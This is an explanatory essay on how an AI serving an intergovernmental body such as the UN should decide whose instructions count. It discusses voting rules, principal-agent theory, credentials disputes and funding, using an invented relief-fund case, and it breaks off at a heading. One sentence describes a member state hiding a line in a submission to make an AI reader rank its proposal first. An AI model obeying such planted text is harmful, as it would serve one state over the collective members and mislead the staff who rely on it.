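# How an AI should serve an international body whose member states disagree

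## What an intergovernmental body is and where AI now works for one

An intergovernmental body is an organisation that states create by agreement and run together under common rules. The United Nations, with 193 member states, is the best known. Another is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose member governments approve the summaries of its climate assessments. Member states act through delegates, who take instructions from their governments. The delegates meet in organs (assemblies, councils, plenaries and their committees), each with its own powers and voting rules. A permanent staff, the secretariat, prepares the meetings and carries out what the organs decide. A mandate is a task or authority that an organ's decision gives the secretariat.

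Secretariats have begun to use AI for parts of this work, such as translation, meeting summaries and first drafts. The members they serve often want opposite things, so the AI needs a way to decide whose instructions count, which is seldom a problem with a single user. Any answer depends on how these bodies reach decisions.

### How a wish becomes an instruction

One government's wishes do not bind the secretariat. A member or the secretariat makes a proposal, and delegates negotiate the wording, mostly in informal sessions. Staff have nothing to carry out until the competent organ adopts a text.

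The UN's technology strategy went through this process in early 2026. The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ), an expert committee on budgets, reviewed the Secretary-General's progress report and published its findings on 4 February in *Status of implementation of the information and communications technology strategy* (2026). Both reports then went to the Fifth Committee, where all members deal with money and administration. It met on 23 February with the reports on its agenda for introduction and general discussion, according to *Fifth Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2026) on UN Transcripts, the UN's website of machine-made meeting transcripts. After five weeks of talks, the chair told delegates on 27 March that consultations had ended overnight and that the drafts in front of them were provisional and still awaited editing, as UN Transcripts' *Fifth Committee,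 27th plenary meeting* (2026) records. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 15 April, and the catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Information and communications technology strategy* (2026) is marked "adopted without vote". An attentive official could probably have guessed most of the content by late March but would have had no new instruction until 15 April.

Consensus means adopting a decision without a vote because no member present formally objects. It requires less than unanimity, since a delegate can say they dislike a text and still let it pass. When members do vote, a simple majority means more votes for than against. A qualified majority is a required share larger than half. In the General Assembly, for example, the UN Charter requires two-thirds of the members "present and voting" for decisions on budgets, recommendations about peace and security, and other "important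 questions". A member that abstains takes part without voting for or against, and the General Assembly does not count it as voting. A veto is one member's power to stop a decision that otherwise has enough votes. In the fifteen-member Security Council, a substantive decision needs nine votes and no vote against from any of the five permanent members, so one permanent member can block a proposal that the other fourteen members support.

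A vote also records who disagreed. The UN General Assembly's *Information and communications technologies for sustainable development* (2025) passed by 181 votes to 2, with 1 abstention. The resolution is the Assembly's decision even though two states are on record as opposing it.

Members sometimes disagree about which voting rule applies. In 1971, before the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing, it decided by 59 votes to 55, with 15 abstentions, that the matter was not an "important question" requiring a two-thirds majority. Software that looks up a body's voting rule may therefore find a rule whose application the members dispute.

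### One agent and many principals

In economics and law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another party, called the principal. Most AI assistants fit a simple version of this relationship. A company builds the model, another business may deploy it, and both set limits. Within those limits, one person types a request and the assistant tries to do what that person wants. If the request is unclear, the assistant can ask and get an answer in seconds.

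On paper, the members of an intergovernmental body form a collective principal, which means they must decide together before they can instruct anybody. In practice they also behave like multiple principals, who each instruct the same agent separately, by writing letters, telephoning officials and attaching conditions to their funding. An experienced official knows that a resolution and an ambassador's letter have different standing, even if the letter is more urgent. A language model receives both as text, often in the same folder, so it has to get the difference in standing from somewhere else, such as its training, its instructions or the way staff label the documents.

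In a secretariat, the AI's user is usually a staff member who also acts on others' behalf. Governments instruct delegates, delegates adopt decisions, the head of the secretariat assigns the work, and a staff member passes some of it to the AI. A request can drift from the mandate at any of these steps, even if everyone acts in good faith.

Asking an intergovernmental body for clarification is also much harder than asking a single user, who can clear up a vague request on the spot. The body may have to call a meeting, and its members may have chosen the vague wording on purpose because nothing clearer would have passed. UN Transcripts' *Ad hoc Working Group on Mandate Implementation Review* (2026) notes that how the UN creates and carries out its mandates has itself become a subject of negotiation since the Secretary-General presented a review of them on 31 July 2025.

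### What AI does in the UN Secretariat

One of the fuller public lists of the UN Secretariat's uses of AI comes from a member state. In November 2026, Kirill Logvinov, who heads the Russian foreign ministry's department for international organisations, said that as far as Moscow knew, the Secretariat used AI to translate, write short summaries of meetings, draft and edit working papers, do a first analysis of documents, and find and condense information (Verpeta, 2026, *Секретариат ООН уже использует нейросети в своей работе, рассказали в МИД РФ*). The UN's spokesperson, Stéphane Dujarric, gave a shorter account later that month, telling reporters that staff use AI in analysis and translation, "but always, always with a human in the loop", meaning that a person checks the output. He added that the UN, like every other organisation, was still working out how best to use the technology (Deen,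 2026, *Artificial Intelligence at the UN*).

Anyone can inspect one of these uses, UN Transcripts, which turns recordings of meetings into text by speech recognition. A notice on pages such as *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) warns that the transcripts are not official records. The warning is sensible, because the transcripts contain errors. Those of both Fifth Committee meetings mentioned above show the chair saying "resumed ATS session", where the words must have been "resumed 80th session". A reader can easily correct that error, but a missing "not" in a delegate's statement would be harder to catch.

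The number of AI projects is also growing outside the Secretariat. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a yearly survey by the UN's telecommunications agency, counted 729 projects from 53 UN entities, up from 406 a year earlier. The count includes many kinds of projects, so it does not measure how much office work AI does. More relevantly, ITU has been working with the UN's conference department and the civil aviation agency on AI for language services.

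The rules for this work exist at several levels. The Chief Executives Board for Coordination (CEB) is made up of the heads of the UN's organisations. In October 2024 its management committee adopted a framework for a model policy on the ethical and responsible use of AI, which each organisation can adapt into its own policy (CEB, *HLCM 48th Session Final Report*, 2025). The board has since endorsed a second framework, which gives non-binding guidance for language services. The Secretariat also has a general policy on data protection and privacy that covers all its activities (United Nations, 2024). Some rules cover a single kind of product. The United Nations' *The Use of AI Generated Audiovisual Content* (2026) specifies when peacekeeping personnel may make, edit or spread AI-generated images and video, and sets minimum standards for authorisation, accuracy, disclosure and human review.

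The World Health Organization (WHO), a separate agency with its own members, has different translation rules for different audiences. *External facing* (2026) allows staff to use approved AI tools on documents for WHO's governing bodies, including the texts on which members decide, only if the language team reviews and approves the result. *Internal facing* (2026), which covers intranet pages, training material and internal emails, requires only a disclaimer when AI alone did the translation.

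Member states have mostly welcomed the tools, with conditions. The General Assembly's 21-member Committee on Conferences discussed them in September 2025. One delegate hoped AI would help with conference planning, translation and access to meetings, another was interested in pilot projects, and a third insisted that any new platform treat the six official languages equally. After two days of informal negotiations, the committee recommended a draft resolution to the Assembly. The text, in the UN Committee on Conferences' *Report of the Committee on Conferences for 2025* (2025), would have the Assembly encourage the exploration of AI "under adequate human oversight" and with quality control, while stressing the "irreplaceable role" of the language services. A later paragraph may matter more for the division of power between member states and the secretariat, since it reserves approval of changes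 to conference policy for member states in their own organs.

Delegates in the Committee on Information also affirmed in 2026 that AI requires human oversight, UN Press reported. In November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres warned that technology can support dialogue and mediation but cannot replace the human relations and trust on which peace depends (Arcia, 2026, *ONU expresa preocupación por efectos de IA en procesos de paz*).

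Staff are less comfortable. In *Artificial Intelligence at UN*, Abdellaoui (2026), who revises translations in Geneva and represents staff, writes that posts stay empty when translators retire, while management raises output targets partly because it expects gains from AI. A person who must approve more and more machine text under time pressure has little real control over it. She also points out that the framework for language services mentions the danger of "de-professionalization" but offers no guarantee on staffing or workload. She quotes Dujarric, who conceded that staff had been cut by about 20 per cent in the previous year and that technology had led to the loss of posts. FICSA, a federation of UN staff associations, wants its members to press for human review, job protection and limits on workload.

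Abdellaoui is a party to a labour dispute and gives no figures for error rates or time spent checking, but her argument does not really depend on them. The phrase "a human in the loop" describes a person's place in a process, but not whether they have the time to read the text and the standing to reject it. Nearly every UN rule above relies on human review, so the rules' value depends largely on the quality of that review.

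### Informing, drafting and acting

The uses so far differ in how close they come to the body's own decisions. At the lowest level, the AI informs members by translating a speech, searching old resolutions, or summarising a report. At the next level, it drafts text for members, which they or their staff can still change or discard. At the highest level, it acts in the body's name, for instance by sending an official notice or releasing money. The uses that Dujarric and Logvinov describe all involve informing or drafting.

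Some UN staff have considered a larger role for AI. In slides from February 2025, the information management unit of the UN's political and peace operations departments suggested that generative AI might be less biased than people at allocating resources, because it bases decisions "solely on input data and rules" (UN DPPA-DPO, 2025). This overstates the case, since a model's training also shapes its output. The suggestion also assumes that the rules are settled. An AI has no friends or relatives to favour, which offers some protection against nepotism but little help when members disagree about what a rule requires.

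The levels overlap, most clearly in translation. Abdellaoui notes that UN translators preserve "negotiated ambiguity", the wording that delegates left open so that each side could accept it. For example, a translator might render "as appropriate" in French as *selon qu'il convient*, roughly "as is fitting", or *le cas échéant*, "should the case arise". The second bears more on whether to act at all. Choosing either one may change the mandate slightly, even though the task seemed only to inform. A summary can do the same by leaving out an objection.

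### The relief fund

In an invented example, a relief fund has fifteen member states and decides by consensus or, failing that, by ten votes at a meeting. Its mandate is to support flood victims "as appropriate". The fund's secretariat uses an AI that reads incoming letters, drafts documents and is technically able to issue payments.

A flood strikes a disputed territory. The members have not met, but ten write to the secretariat asking it to pay now, four write to object, and one is silent.

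The fund requires two-thirds of its whole membership, or ten of fifteen, whereas the General Assembly requires two-thirds of those who vote. If nine members voted in favour, four voted against and two abstained, the proposal would pass under the Assembly's rule, with nine votes out of thirteen, or 69 per cent. It would fail in the fund, where abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting against. The ten letter-writers have exactly the number they need, provided that all ten attend and vote as they wrote. If one of them did not, the outcome would depend on the silent member.

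It is unclear whether the ten letters count as votes or only indicate how those governments would vote. The fund may not need a new decision, because its mandate already covers flood victims. But someone would still have to judge whether paying in a disputed territory is "appropriate", and it is unclear whether that falls to the secretariat, the members or the AI. The four objectors may oppose the payment itself or only what it would imply about who governs the territory, and their letters might not make clear which. Nobody knows whether the government that has not replied agrees, disagrees or has not yet read the correspondence.

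Smaller tasks raise questions too. If a staff member asks for a summary of the letters, should the summary open with the count of ten to four? If the AI drafts a decision for a meeting, what should it call the territory, and should it offer the members one option or several? And how much should the answers change when people are waiting for shelter and a payment may be impossible to recover?

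## The view that the AI should follow only the body's adopted decisions

On this view, an AI in a secretariat should follow the same rule as an international civil servant, who carries out what the competent organ has adopted and takes orders from no single member state. Governments settled on this rule for human staff long before language models existed. The ten letters asking the relief fund to pay would be evidence of what ten governments want, but the AI would have no more duty to obey those governments than the four that object.

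### The rule for human staff

Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN's second Secretary-General, traced the rule's history and defended it in an Oxford lecture, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (1961). The first planners of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, assumed that a truly international staff was impossible, so they proposed nine national secretaries, each with assistants from the same country. Eric Drummond, the League's first Secretary-General, instead built a staff from many countries who answered to the League alone, and its regulations barred them from taking instructions from governments.

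The founders of the UN copied the ban almost word for word into Article 100 of the Charter, under which the Secretary-General and the staff may not "seek or receive instructions" from any government or other authority outside the organisation. In the same article, the members promise not to try to influence the staff in their work.

Article 100 covers the Secretary-General and the staff, not an AI, but staff can hardly escape its ban on taking instructions from governments by using software that follows those instructions. If a system gives extra weight to letters from one government, the officials who rely on it are receiving instructions indirectly. Member states also promise not to try to influence the secretariat, and a government would break that promise if it hid a line in a submission telling any AI that reads it to rank the government's proposal first.

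When Hammarskjöld gave the lecture, the Soviet Union was accusing him of bias over the UN's operation in the Congo. In July 1960 the Security Council had authorised him to give the Congolese central government military assistance. The government then split into rival centres of authority, each with its own supporters among UN members, so almost anything he did would go against somebody's wishes. The Council often lacked the votes to tell him what to do next.

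Hammarskjöld considered and rejected the argument that he should have stopped until the organ could give him guidance. He said an adopted resolution binds the secretariat until the organ withdraws it, even if some states argued or voted against it. In his view, the Secretary-General should go back to the organ for guidance whenever there is a chance of getting any. Otherwise he should carry out the text with the help of the Charter, international law and earlier decisions, and in no state's particular interest. Hammarskjöld took neutrality to mean freedom from national influence in carrying out a decision, so a neutral secretariat could still act on matters that members dispute.

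This makes the view less passive than it may sound. Although the AI would not act on a member's request alone, it would keep carrying out an adopted decision rather than stop just because a member complained.

### Why the members count as one principal

Political scientists have put the same idea in terms of principals and agents. *Delegation to International Organizations* (Nielson and Tierney, 2003) proposes a theory of why international bodies depart from what their members want and how members rein them in, with the World Bank's environmental reforms as its case. The problems it addresses include common agency, in which one agent serves several parties.

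The answer depends on whether those parties form a collective principal or multiple principals. Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, distinguishes the two by whether one party can change the agent's instructions alone. In the United States, the President and Congress can each reward or punish a government agency without the other's consent, so the agency has multiple principals. A member of the Security Council cannot redirect the Council's inspectors by itself, so it is part of a collective principal, and the existing instructions stand if the group cannot agree. Tierney borrows a comparison from David Lake, a liberal political scientist who lived in a heavily Republican congressional district. Lake disliked how his representative voted, but the representative was not shirking by siding with most of Lake's neighbours.

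The number of members needed to give an instruction depends on the body. NATO's council must be unanimous to change the orders of a commander it has appointed. On the World Bank's board a majority of shares is enough, and by Tierney's count as few as eight of 181 states could hold one. An AI would need a different rule for each body.

The Security Council's arms inspectors in Iraq had to apply this distinction under heavy pressure. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to verify that Iraq destroyed its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. In 1998, Russia and France complained that the inspectors were too aggressive. According to Tierney, UNSCOM refused every time to soften its methods unless the Council as a whole told it to. In 2002 and 2003, the United States pressed UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, for a finding that would win votes for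 war, with little success. After American forces occupied the country, a far larger search found no evidence that Iraq still had such weapons when they invaded.

This is a single case, and the inspectors had unusual protection because new orders needed the agreement of all five permanent members, who seldom agreed after 1995. It is harder for staff to refuse a powerful member when a simple majority can quickly change their orders, because that member may gather the votes to do so.

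### Four checks before acting

An AI could apply the view by asking four things before it acts in the body's name:

1. Who is speaking? The AI matches the message to a current list of accredited delegates and authorised staff, and does not rely on the letterhead.
2. Is the organ competent? A budget committee cannot send peacekeepers, and a working group usually cannot bind the full membership.
3. Did the organ adopt the text? The AI looks for the official record of adoption. A draft or a pile of supportive letters is not enough.
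4. Does the task fall within the decision? The AI compares the request with what the text authorises, including any limits on money, place and time.

Most requests will come from staff, who should not have to cite a resolution every time they need a translation. Article 98 of the United Nations Charter lets UN organs entrust tasks to the Secretary-General, and the AI needs to be able to trace a request back to such a task. Staff could record this link once for routine work, but the AI should check it again for each payment or official notice. Vague mandates make the fourth check hard, so an AI needs separate rules for interpreting them.

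The AI would give a single member information but would not act on that member's request alone. Suppose a delegate asks the relief fund's AI to freeze a payment that the members have approved. The AI could send the delegate the decision behind the payment, explain how to get a proposal to stop the payment onto the agenda, and forward the request to the head of the secretariat, but the payment would go ahead. Any other member could get the same help on the same terms, because helping only some delegates would favour them.

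However, information alone can sway members. The inspectors in Iraq had no formal power over the Council's agenda, yet Tierney notes that what they chose to report or withhold had a major influence on it. An AI that routinely answers delegates' questions would have some similar influence. A log of its answers, open to every member, would let members see that influence and object to it, but would not remove it.

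### Two letters for one seat

It is hard to determine who speaks for a state when two governments claim the same seat. At the UN, a state's credentials are the letter naming its representatives. A nine-member Credentials Committee examines the letters and reports to the General Assembly, which makes the final decision.

In 2021 the Taliban and Myanmar's generals each tried to replace the envoys appointed by the governments they had overthrown. The UN General Assembly put off both decisions without a vote (UN News, *General Assembly defers decision on Afghanistan and Myanmar seats*). In December 2022 it did so again and also postponed a decision on Libya's seat, which left the sitting envoys in place (Cyprus Mail, 2022).

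According to the United Nations committee's 2024 report, Myanmar's foreign ministry wrote on 13 August and its ambassador in New York sent a rival letter on 16 August. Afghanistan's mission in New York wrote on 3 September, and the foreign ministry sent a rival letter a week later. Software that ranked ministries above missions would have chosen the side without the seat both times. Software that went by the latest letter would have chosen the side with the seat for Myanmar but not for Afghanistan.

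The Assembly again deferred its decision on the dispute over Myanmar in December 2025, according to BNI's *UN General Assembly keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun as Myanmar’s UN representative*. In September 2026 the military-backed government protested that the ambassador, who is loyal to the ousted leader Aung San Suu Kyi, was holding the office illegitimately (Frontier Myanmar, *Myanmar regime says UN envoy illegitimate ahead of credentials decision*, 2026). By 3 December the Assembly had decided to keep him, and 191 civil society organisations welcomed this in Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026).

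Based on this record, an AI can by default treat the sitting envoy as speaking for the state until the Assembly decides otherwise, without forming an opinion on which government is legitimate. This default has limits. Afghanistan's envoy holds the seat but did not address the Assembly in September 2026, for the sixth year in a row (Rahmati, 2026, *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year*). An envoy also cannot open a road that a rival government controls. If the authorities on the ground write to say which roads are safe for relief trucks, the AI should pass that on as information, even though their letter does not count as coming from the member state.

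### Khrushchev's objection

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought the model was based on a fiction. "While there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men," he told the American journalist Walter Lippmann, in the version Hammarskjöld quoted at Oxford. In September 1960 Khrushchev had proposed replacing the Secretary-General with three people, one each from the Western, socialist and neutral states, who would have to agree before they acted. Diplomats called this arrangement the troika, after the Russian word for a team of three horses.

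Two weeks after the lecture, Hammarskjöld conceded to reporters that there may be no neutral person, but said that a person of integrity can still take neutral actions. Judges, for example, have sympathies but must keep them out of their judgments. The troika also had a practical defect, because a bloc that lost a vote could have used its own member of the three to stop the decision from being carried out. Members would have had to win every argument twice, once to adopt a decision and once to have it carried out.

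Khrushchev's doubt that officials can be neutral also applies to AI, because researchers have measured political leanings in language models. Hammarskjöld ultimately relied on the official's conscience, and a secretariat cannot rely on that with software. But staff can test a model far more thoroughly than an official. They can submit the same request a thousand times, changing only the member's name, then compare the answers and repeat this after every update. The comparison is a test of what Hammarskjöld called neutral action, at least in the situations that staff think to include.

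Requiring models from rival blocs to all agree before a payment goes out would bring back the second veto. It would be more reasonable to have several models check a translation or a summary, because a disagreement would send the text to a person without blocking anything.

### Members who pay separately

Money is a harder problem for this view, because members often pay separately and so act as several principals, even though they vote as one. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed this kind of common agency in 1986. In their model, several principals independently offer rewards to the same agent, and the agent responds to the combined offers.

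Suppose the relief fund can either build shelters or dig wells. Thirteen members prefer shelters and would together give $8 million for them, while two rich members offer $11 million for wells. The members would vote thirteen to two for shelters, but an agent that chose the option with the most funding would dig wells.

In 2021, donors earmarked 61 per cent of the UN's $60 billion budget for specific uses, according to Graham's *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations* (2024). The share was nearly 80 per cent in the part of the UN that delivers aid and development projects. In 2023, unrestricted "core" contributions made up 18.8 per cent of the money for that work, according to the UN Economic and Social Council's *Key Messages from the 2025 Report on Funding of the UN Development* (2025). The members' governing bodies do not directly control the earmarked money.

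A defender of the view can reply that the members themselves allowed donors to attach conditions to their money. Graham traces the practice to rule changes that began in the 1960s, after states such as the Netherlands and Sweden offered money for specific purposes. On this reply, a donor's condition counts because the body's own financial rules allow it, and only for projects within the body's mandate.

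The reply saves the principle but leaves a serious problem, because a project that one donor designed and paid for would pass all four checks. The AI could help to carry out hundreds of these projects while the priorities that members had adopted together went short of money. *Money and multilateralism* (Graham, 2015) argues that funding rules are part of an organisation's governance, and an AI that looks only at resolutions would miss that part. The AI could usefully give members regular reports on which of their adopted priorities have no funding, and members would still decide whether to pay for them.

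Conditions on money that a member already owes need different treatment. In mid-2026 the United States owed just over $2 billion to the UN's regular budget. Hendra (2026), in *Cut to the Quick*, cites a diplomatic note in which the United States said it aimed to pay a significant part of that year's dues if the Secretary-General carried out nine "quick win" reforms. If a staff member asks an AI to start work on one of the nine, the AI should disregard the possible payment and check whether the Secretary-General can make the change on his own authority or needs a decision from the Assembly.

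### Drift, and the difficulty of correcting it

An agent can also stray from its mandate even when nobody pressures it to. *Delegation under anarchy*, by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, begins with the protests at the World Trade Organization's 1999 meeting in Seattle, where a central complaint was that global institutions had become "runaway" bureaucracies.

Many scholars attribute drift to self-interest, since staff may want larger budgets and more authority. An AI has no salary or career to protect, but it could still drift in the way Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore described in 1999. In their account, procedures that officials adopt as a means can become ends, and officials keep applying them where they make no sense. An AI that sends ten thousand requests through one procedure could make that mistake far more often than an office of people could.

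Honest people can also disagree about whether an agent has drifted at all. UNSCOM set up an intelligence analysis unit despite American objections and then, in 1995, a unit to uncover Iraqi concealment despite Russian objections. Tierney regards the inspectors as faithful to their 1991 mandate. A Russian diplomat might have said they had drifted from it, and the Council could not settle the matter because its members were divided.

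States often struggle to take back a power they have delegated to an international body. *Unintended Agency Problems* (Bradford, Gadinis and Linos, 2018) attributes this to the consensus rule. States insist on consensus to protect themselves from one another, but the same rule makes it almost impossible to collect the votes to reverse a delegation. If only an adopted decision can correct the AI, the AI has the most freedom when members disagree the most.

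Members could give the AI's authority an end date, so that it lapses unless they renew it. Under a consensus rule, those who want to stop the AI would then no longer need everyone's agreement, but one member could also end a programme that all the others want by blocking renewal. An end date therefore suits software that issues payments better than software that translates. An AI is also easier to stop than a commission or a court. It has no mandate of its own, so the head of the secretariat can switch it off without waiting for the members.

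Member states have less control over AI if every department sets up its own system. Graham, in *International organizations as collective agents*, studied the World Health Organization's efforts to improve health systems between 1982 and 2008 and found that internal fragmentation weakened the members' means of control. An AI would be easier to supervise with one shared set of checks and one log than with separate arrangements in each department.

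### The vendor and the host country

The ban in Article 100 also covers outside authorities other than governments, and an AI vendor could become one. A vendor can change a model's behaviour with an update that nobody in the secretariat requested or noticed. The vendor's home government may be able to make it hand over data or drop a customer.

Host countries have tested the secretariat's independence before. In 1952 and 1953, American authorities publicly investigated the loyalty of US citizens on the UN's staff. Hammarskjöld recalled the Secretary-General's position that dismissing someone on a government's suspicion, without seeing the evidence, would amount to taking instructions from that government. The same reasoning would apply to a host government's unexplained request to cut off a delegate's access to the AI. Hosts still have practical power that no resolution removes. In September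 2026 the Assembly voted almost unanimously to rebuke the United States for blocking a foreign leader from attending its annual gathering in New York, according to Raw Story's *UN rebukes ‘indefensible’ Trump admin move on world stage with near-unanimous vote* (2026).

The end of UNSCOM illustrates the risk of hidden control by a member state. The commission formally answered only to the Security Council, but in 1998 and 1999 credible evidence emerged that the United States had sent intelligence officers into Iraq with the inspectors, and that these officers had planted listening devices there. UNSCOM's staff did not have to sign the usual UN documents forbidding them to represent their home countries' interests. The Council replaced the commission with UNMOVIC, whose staff came under the ordinary civil-service rules. Tierney, who otherwise puts great weight on formal rules, admits that the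 episode shows the limits of looking only at them.

For a similar reason, Hammarskjöld worried about officials on loan from their governments. Many did good work, but their future depended on someone else, and he expected serious strains if short-term officials made up more than about a third of the staff. An AI that a secretariat rents from a company is in a similar position for as long as it serves, because its future depends on the company.

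A secretariat can reduce its dependence on the vendor by running a model on its own servers and testing each update before it takes effect. It can also keep the power to release money in a separate system that the vendor cannot access. States once pursued the same goal by placing organisations in small, neutral countries far from their rivals' capitals, as Bradford and colleagues describe. Neutral options are scarcer for AI because few countries produce leading models.

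### What this AI does about the flood

The relief fund's AI would first verify the letters. If one of the ten requests came from a foreign ministry whose rival holds the country's seat, only nine members would be asking for payment, one fewer than a vote requires. Ten genuine letters would still not be a decision, so the AI would not pay because of them. It also would not treat the four objections as a veto.

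It then turns to the mandate the members did adopt, which is to support flood victims "as appropriate". If the fund's rules let the head of the secretariat judge what is appropriate, the AI gives the head the relevant texts, any earlier payments in disputed territory, and a warning that the money may be impossible to recover. If the head approves, the AI pays, even though four members object. If the rules reserve that judgement for the members, the AI drafts the notice for an urgent meeting and prepares the payment so it can go out within minutes of a vote. If nobody can tell who has the authority, the AI does not assume that it has the authority itself, and refers the matter to the head.

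In the meantime, the AI can do work that the mandate clearly covers, such as relief for undisputed areas hit by the same flood. If one of the ten governments offers to pay the whole cost, the AI checks the offer against the fund's rules on earmarked gifts, and that government still has only one vote.

Anyone who holds this view has to accept that if the earliest possible meeting is five days away, people in the disputed territory may spend five days without shelter even though two-thirds of the members want to help them. The ten governments can send their own aid in the meantime, but they cannot have the fund's money until someone with the authority to do so releases it.

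## The view that the AI should act for the majority

On this view, an AI that works for a group of states should do what most of them want. Ten of the relief fund's members want to pay for shelter and four do not, so if the fund withholds the money, the four get their way. Any decision will disappoint some members, and defenders of majority rule would rather disappoint four governments than ten.

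The view contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the AI should carry out decisions that members adopted by majority vote. The second is that, when nobody has voted, the AI may act on an inferred majority, which it works out from letters, statements or predictions. Most arguments for majority rule support only the first claim.

### Why the larger side should win

In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952), the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority voting is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions:

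1. The rule always gives a single result, which may be a tie.
2. It treats all voters alike, so if two members swap votes, the result stays the same.
3. It treats both options alike, so if every member switches sides, the result switches too.
4. It responds to every vote. If an option is tied or ahead and one member moves towards it, that option wins.

The proof starts with a rule that treats voters alike, so only the number of votes on each side can matter. Suppose seven members want to pay and seven do not. If they all switched sides, the numbers would be the same, so the result must be a tie if the rule also treats the options alike. One more vote for paying breaks the tie, and further votes for paying cannot reverse the result.

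Simple majority also gives members the best chance of getting their way, as the political scientist Douglas Rae argued in 1969. Suppose each of fifteen members is equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, independently of the rest. Each then gets the result it wants about 60 per cent of the time under simple majority, 56 per cent if a proposal needs ten votes, and barely more than half the time if a single member can block it. A state therefore has good reason to choose simple majority if it does not know which side it will be on in future votes, but not if it expects to lose nearly all of them.

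For their most important decisions, many intergovernmental bodies reject at least one of May's conditions. Weighted votes and vetoes treat members differently. A two-thirds requirement makes it harder to act than to do nothing, which can be sensible if an action cannot be reversed. The relief fund's ten-vote rule does this too, so May's theorem is an argument against that rule. The theorem also applies only to a choice between two options. With three or more, majorities can contradict one another.

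### When a majority is likely to be right

A majority may also be right more often than a single member. The French mathematician Condorcet published the first result of this kind in 1785. It applies to a majority vote between two options when the voters are competent and independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. Competent voters are right more often than not, and voters are independent if one's mistake does not make another's more likely. If fifteen independent members are each right with probability 0.6, their majority is right about 79 per cent of the time, and with 193 such members it is right over 99 per cent of the time.

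The benefit shrinks when members follow one another. If the fifteen vote as three blocs of five, there are effectively only three voters, and the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. If each member is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of fifteen independent members does worse than a single member and is right about 21 per cent of the time. Dietrich (2008) argues that no single notion of probability justifies both of Condorcet's assumptions.

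A more basic limit is that the theorem assumes one option is objectively correct. Whether trucks can reach the flooded territory this week is a question with a right answer. If ten governments think they can and four think they cannot, and each is independently right with probability 0.6, the odds are about 11 to 1 that the ten are right, starting from even odds. (A phone call to a truck driver might still be better evidence.)

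But the four may object because they think a payment would strengthen a rival's claim to the territory. All the governments could then agree about the roads, the number of victims and the cost, and still want different things. The count would be no evidence about who is right, because the four have not made a mistake that a larger group could correct. The AI should find out why members disagree before it treats the size of the majority as evidence. Where interests conflict, the argument for majority rule has to be that it is fair to the members.

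### Whose majority

Whether acting for the majority is fair depends on whether states or people are counted. Article 18 of the United Nations Charter gives every member of the General Assembly one vote, so 97 of the 193 members are a majority. On UN population estimates for mid-2023, the 97 least populous members have about 278 million people between them, or 3.4 per cent of humanity. The 129 least populous, enough for two-thirds of the membership, have under 9 per cent. World Federalist Movement – Canada's *Binding UNGA Decisions Without Charter Amendment* (2017) points out that 65 states with about 1 per cent of the world's population could block a decision that needs a two-thirds majority.

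These are extreme cases, since the smallest states do not vote as a bloc. Counting people instead of states would create the opposite problem, because the seven most populous members contain about 52 per cent of the world's people and could outvote the other 186. It would also assume that each government speaks for its whole population, including people who never had a chance to vote for it.

The European Union counts both states and people. Its Council, where national ministers meet, adopts about 80 per cent of EU legislation by qualified majority. This requires the support of at least 55 per cent of the states (15 of 27), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*. An abstention counts as a vote against. At least four states must oppose a proposal to block it on population grounds, so three large countries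 cannot block one that the other 24 support.

At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in economic crisis, votes mostly follow members' financial commitments, called quotas. Larger economies have larger quotas. Most day-to-day decisions, such as approving a loan programme, need half of the voting power, but major ones, such as changing quotas or selling gold, need 85 per cent (IMF, 2016). The United States has 16.49 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), so the other members cannot reach 85 per cent without it.

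Small changes in voting weights can remove a member's veto. Researchers at Boston University calculated that applying the IMF's current quota formula strictly would cut the American share to 13.99 per cent, too little to block a major decision alone, and raise China's from 6.08 to 13.84 per cent. According to an IMF (2026) policy paper, members disagree about whether the formula still meets its principles and have agreed to develop a new one.

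Suppose the ten governments that want the relief fund to pay have 30 per cent of the members' combined population and provide 25 per cent of the fund's money. They would win a two-thirds vote if each state had one vote. They would lose under the EU's rule because they represent too few people, and under a rule like the IMF's because they contribute too little. An AI told to "act for the majority" could reach either result by choosing whether to count states, people or contributions. It needs to take the voting weights from the body's own rules, including rules that are easy to criticise.

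### Adopted and inferred majorities

Once members have adopted a decision under those rules, both this view and the view that the AI should follow only adopted decisions would have the AI follow it. The AI would still have to check whether the decision had taken effect. For example, the IMF's Board of Governors approved an increase in quotas in 2023, but the wider reform could not go ahead without the United States. Congress had not authorised American participation by December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

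The two views differ when no vote has taken place. The IMF's Executive Board, which now has 25 directors, comes close to acting on an inferred majority. Since 1946, its chair has normally identified the "sense of the meeting" instead of holding a formal vote. This is a position whose supporters would have enough votes to win if the board voted, according to the IMF's *Qualifiers Used in Summings Up of Executive Board Meetings* (2017). The chair's summary uses set words for the level of support, such as "some" for five or six directors and "most" for fifteen or more. The summary can itself be a decision of the board.

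This is not a good precedent for an AI that acts on letters. The chair listens to directors who have just heard one another's arguments, and any director can demand a formal vote under the IMF's *By-Laws, Rules and Regulations* (2019). In the flood case, at least one of the four objectors would surely demand one. The board also typically adopts a specific text when a decision uses the IMF's money.

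The EU distinguishes more sharply between an expected majority and a formal vote. Ambassadors may say in advance how their ministers intend to vote. This "indicative vote" helps the Council's presidency judge whether a text is ready, but it does not adopt the text. Only ministers can vote, because voting is "a political and legal act" (Council of the European Union, *How does the Council vote?*). An AI could likewise estimate support to help a chair decide when to call a vote.

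### The case for acting without a vote

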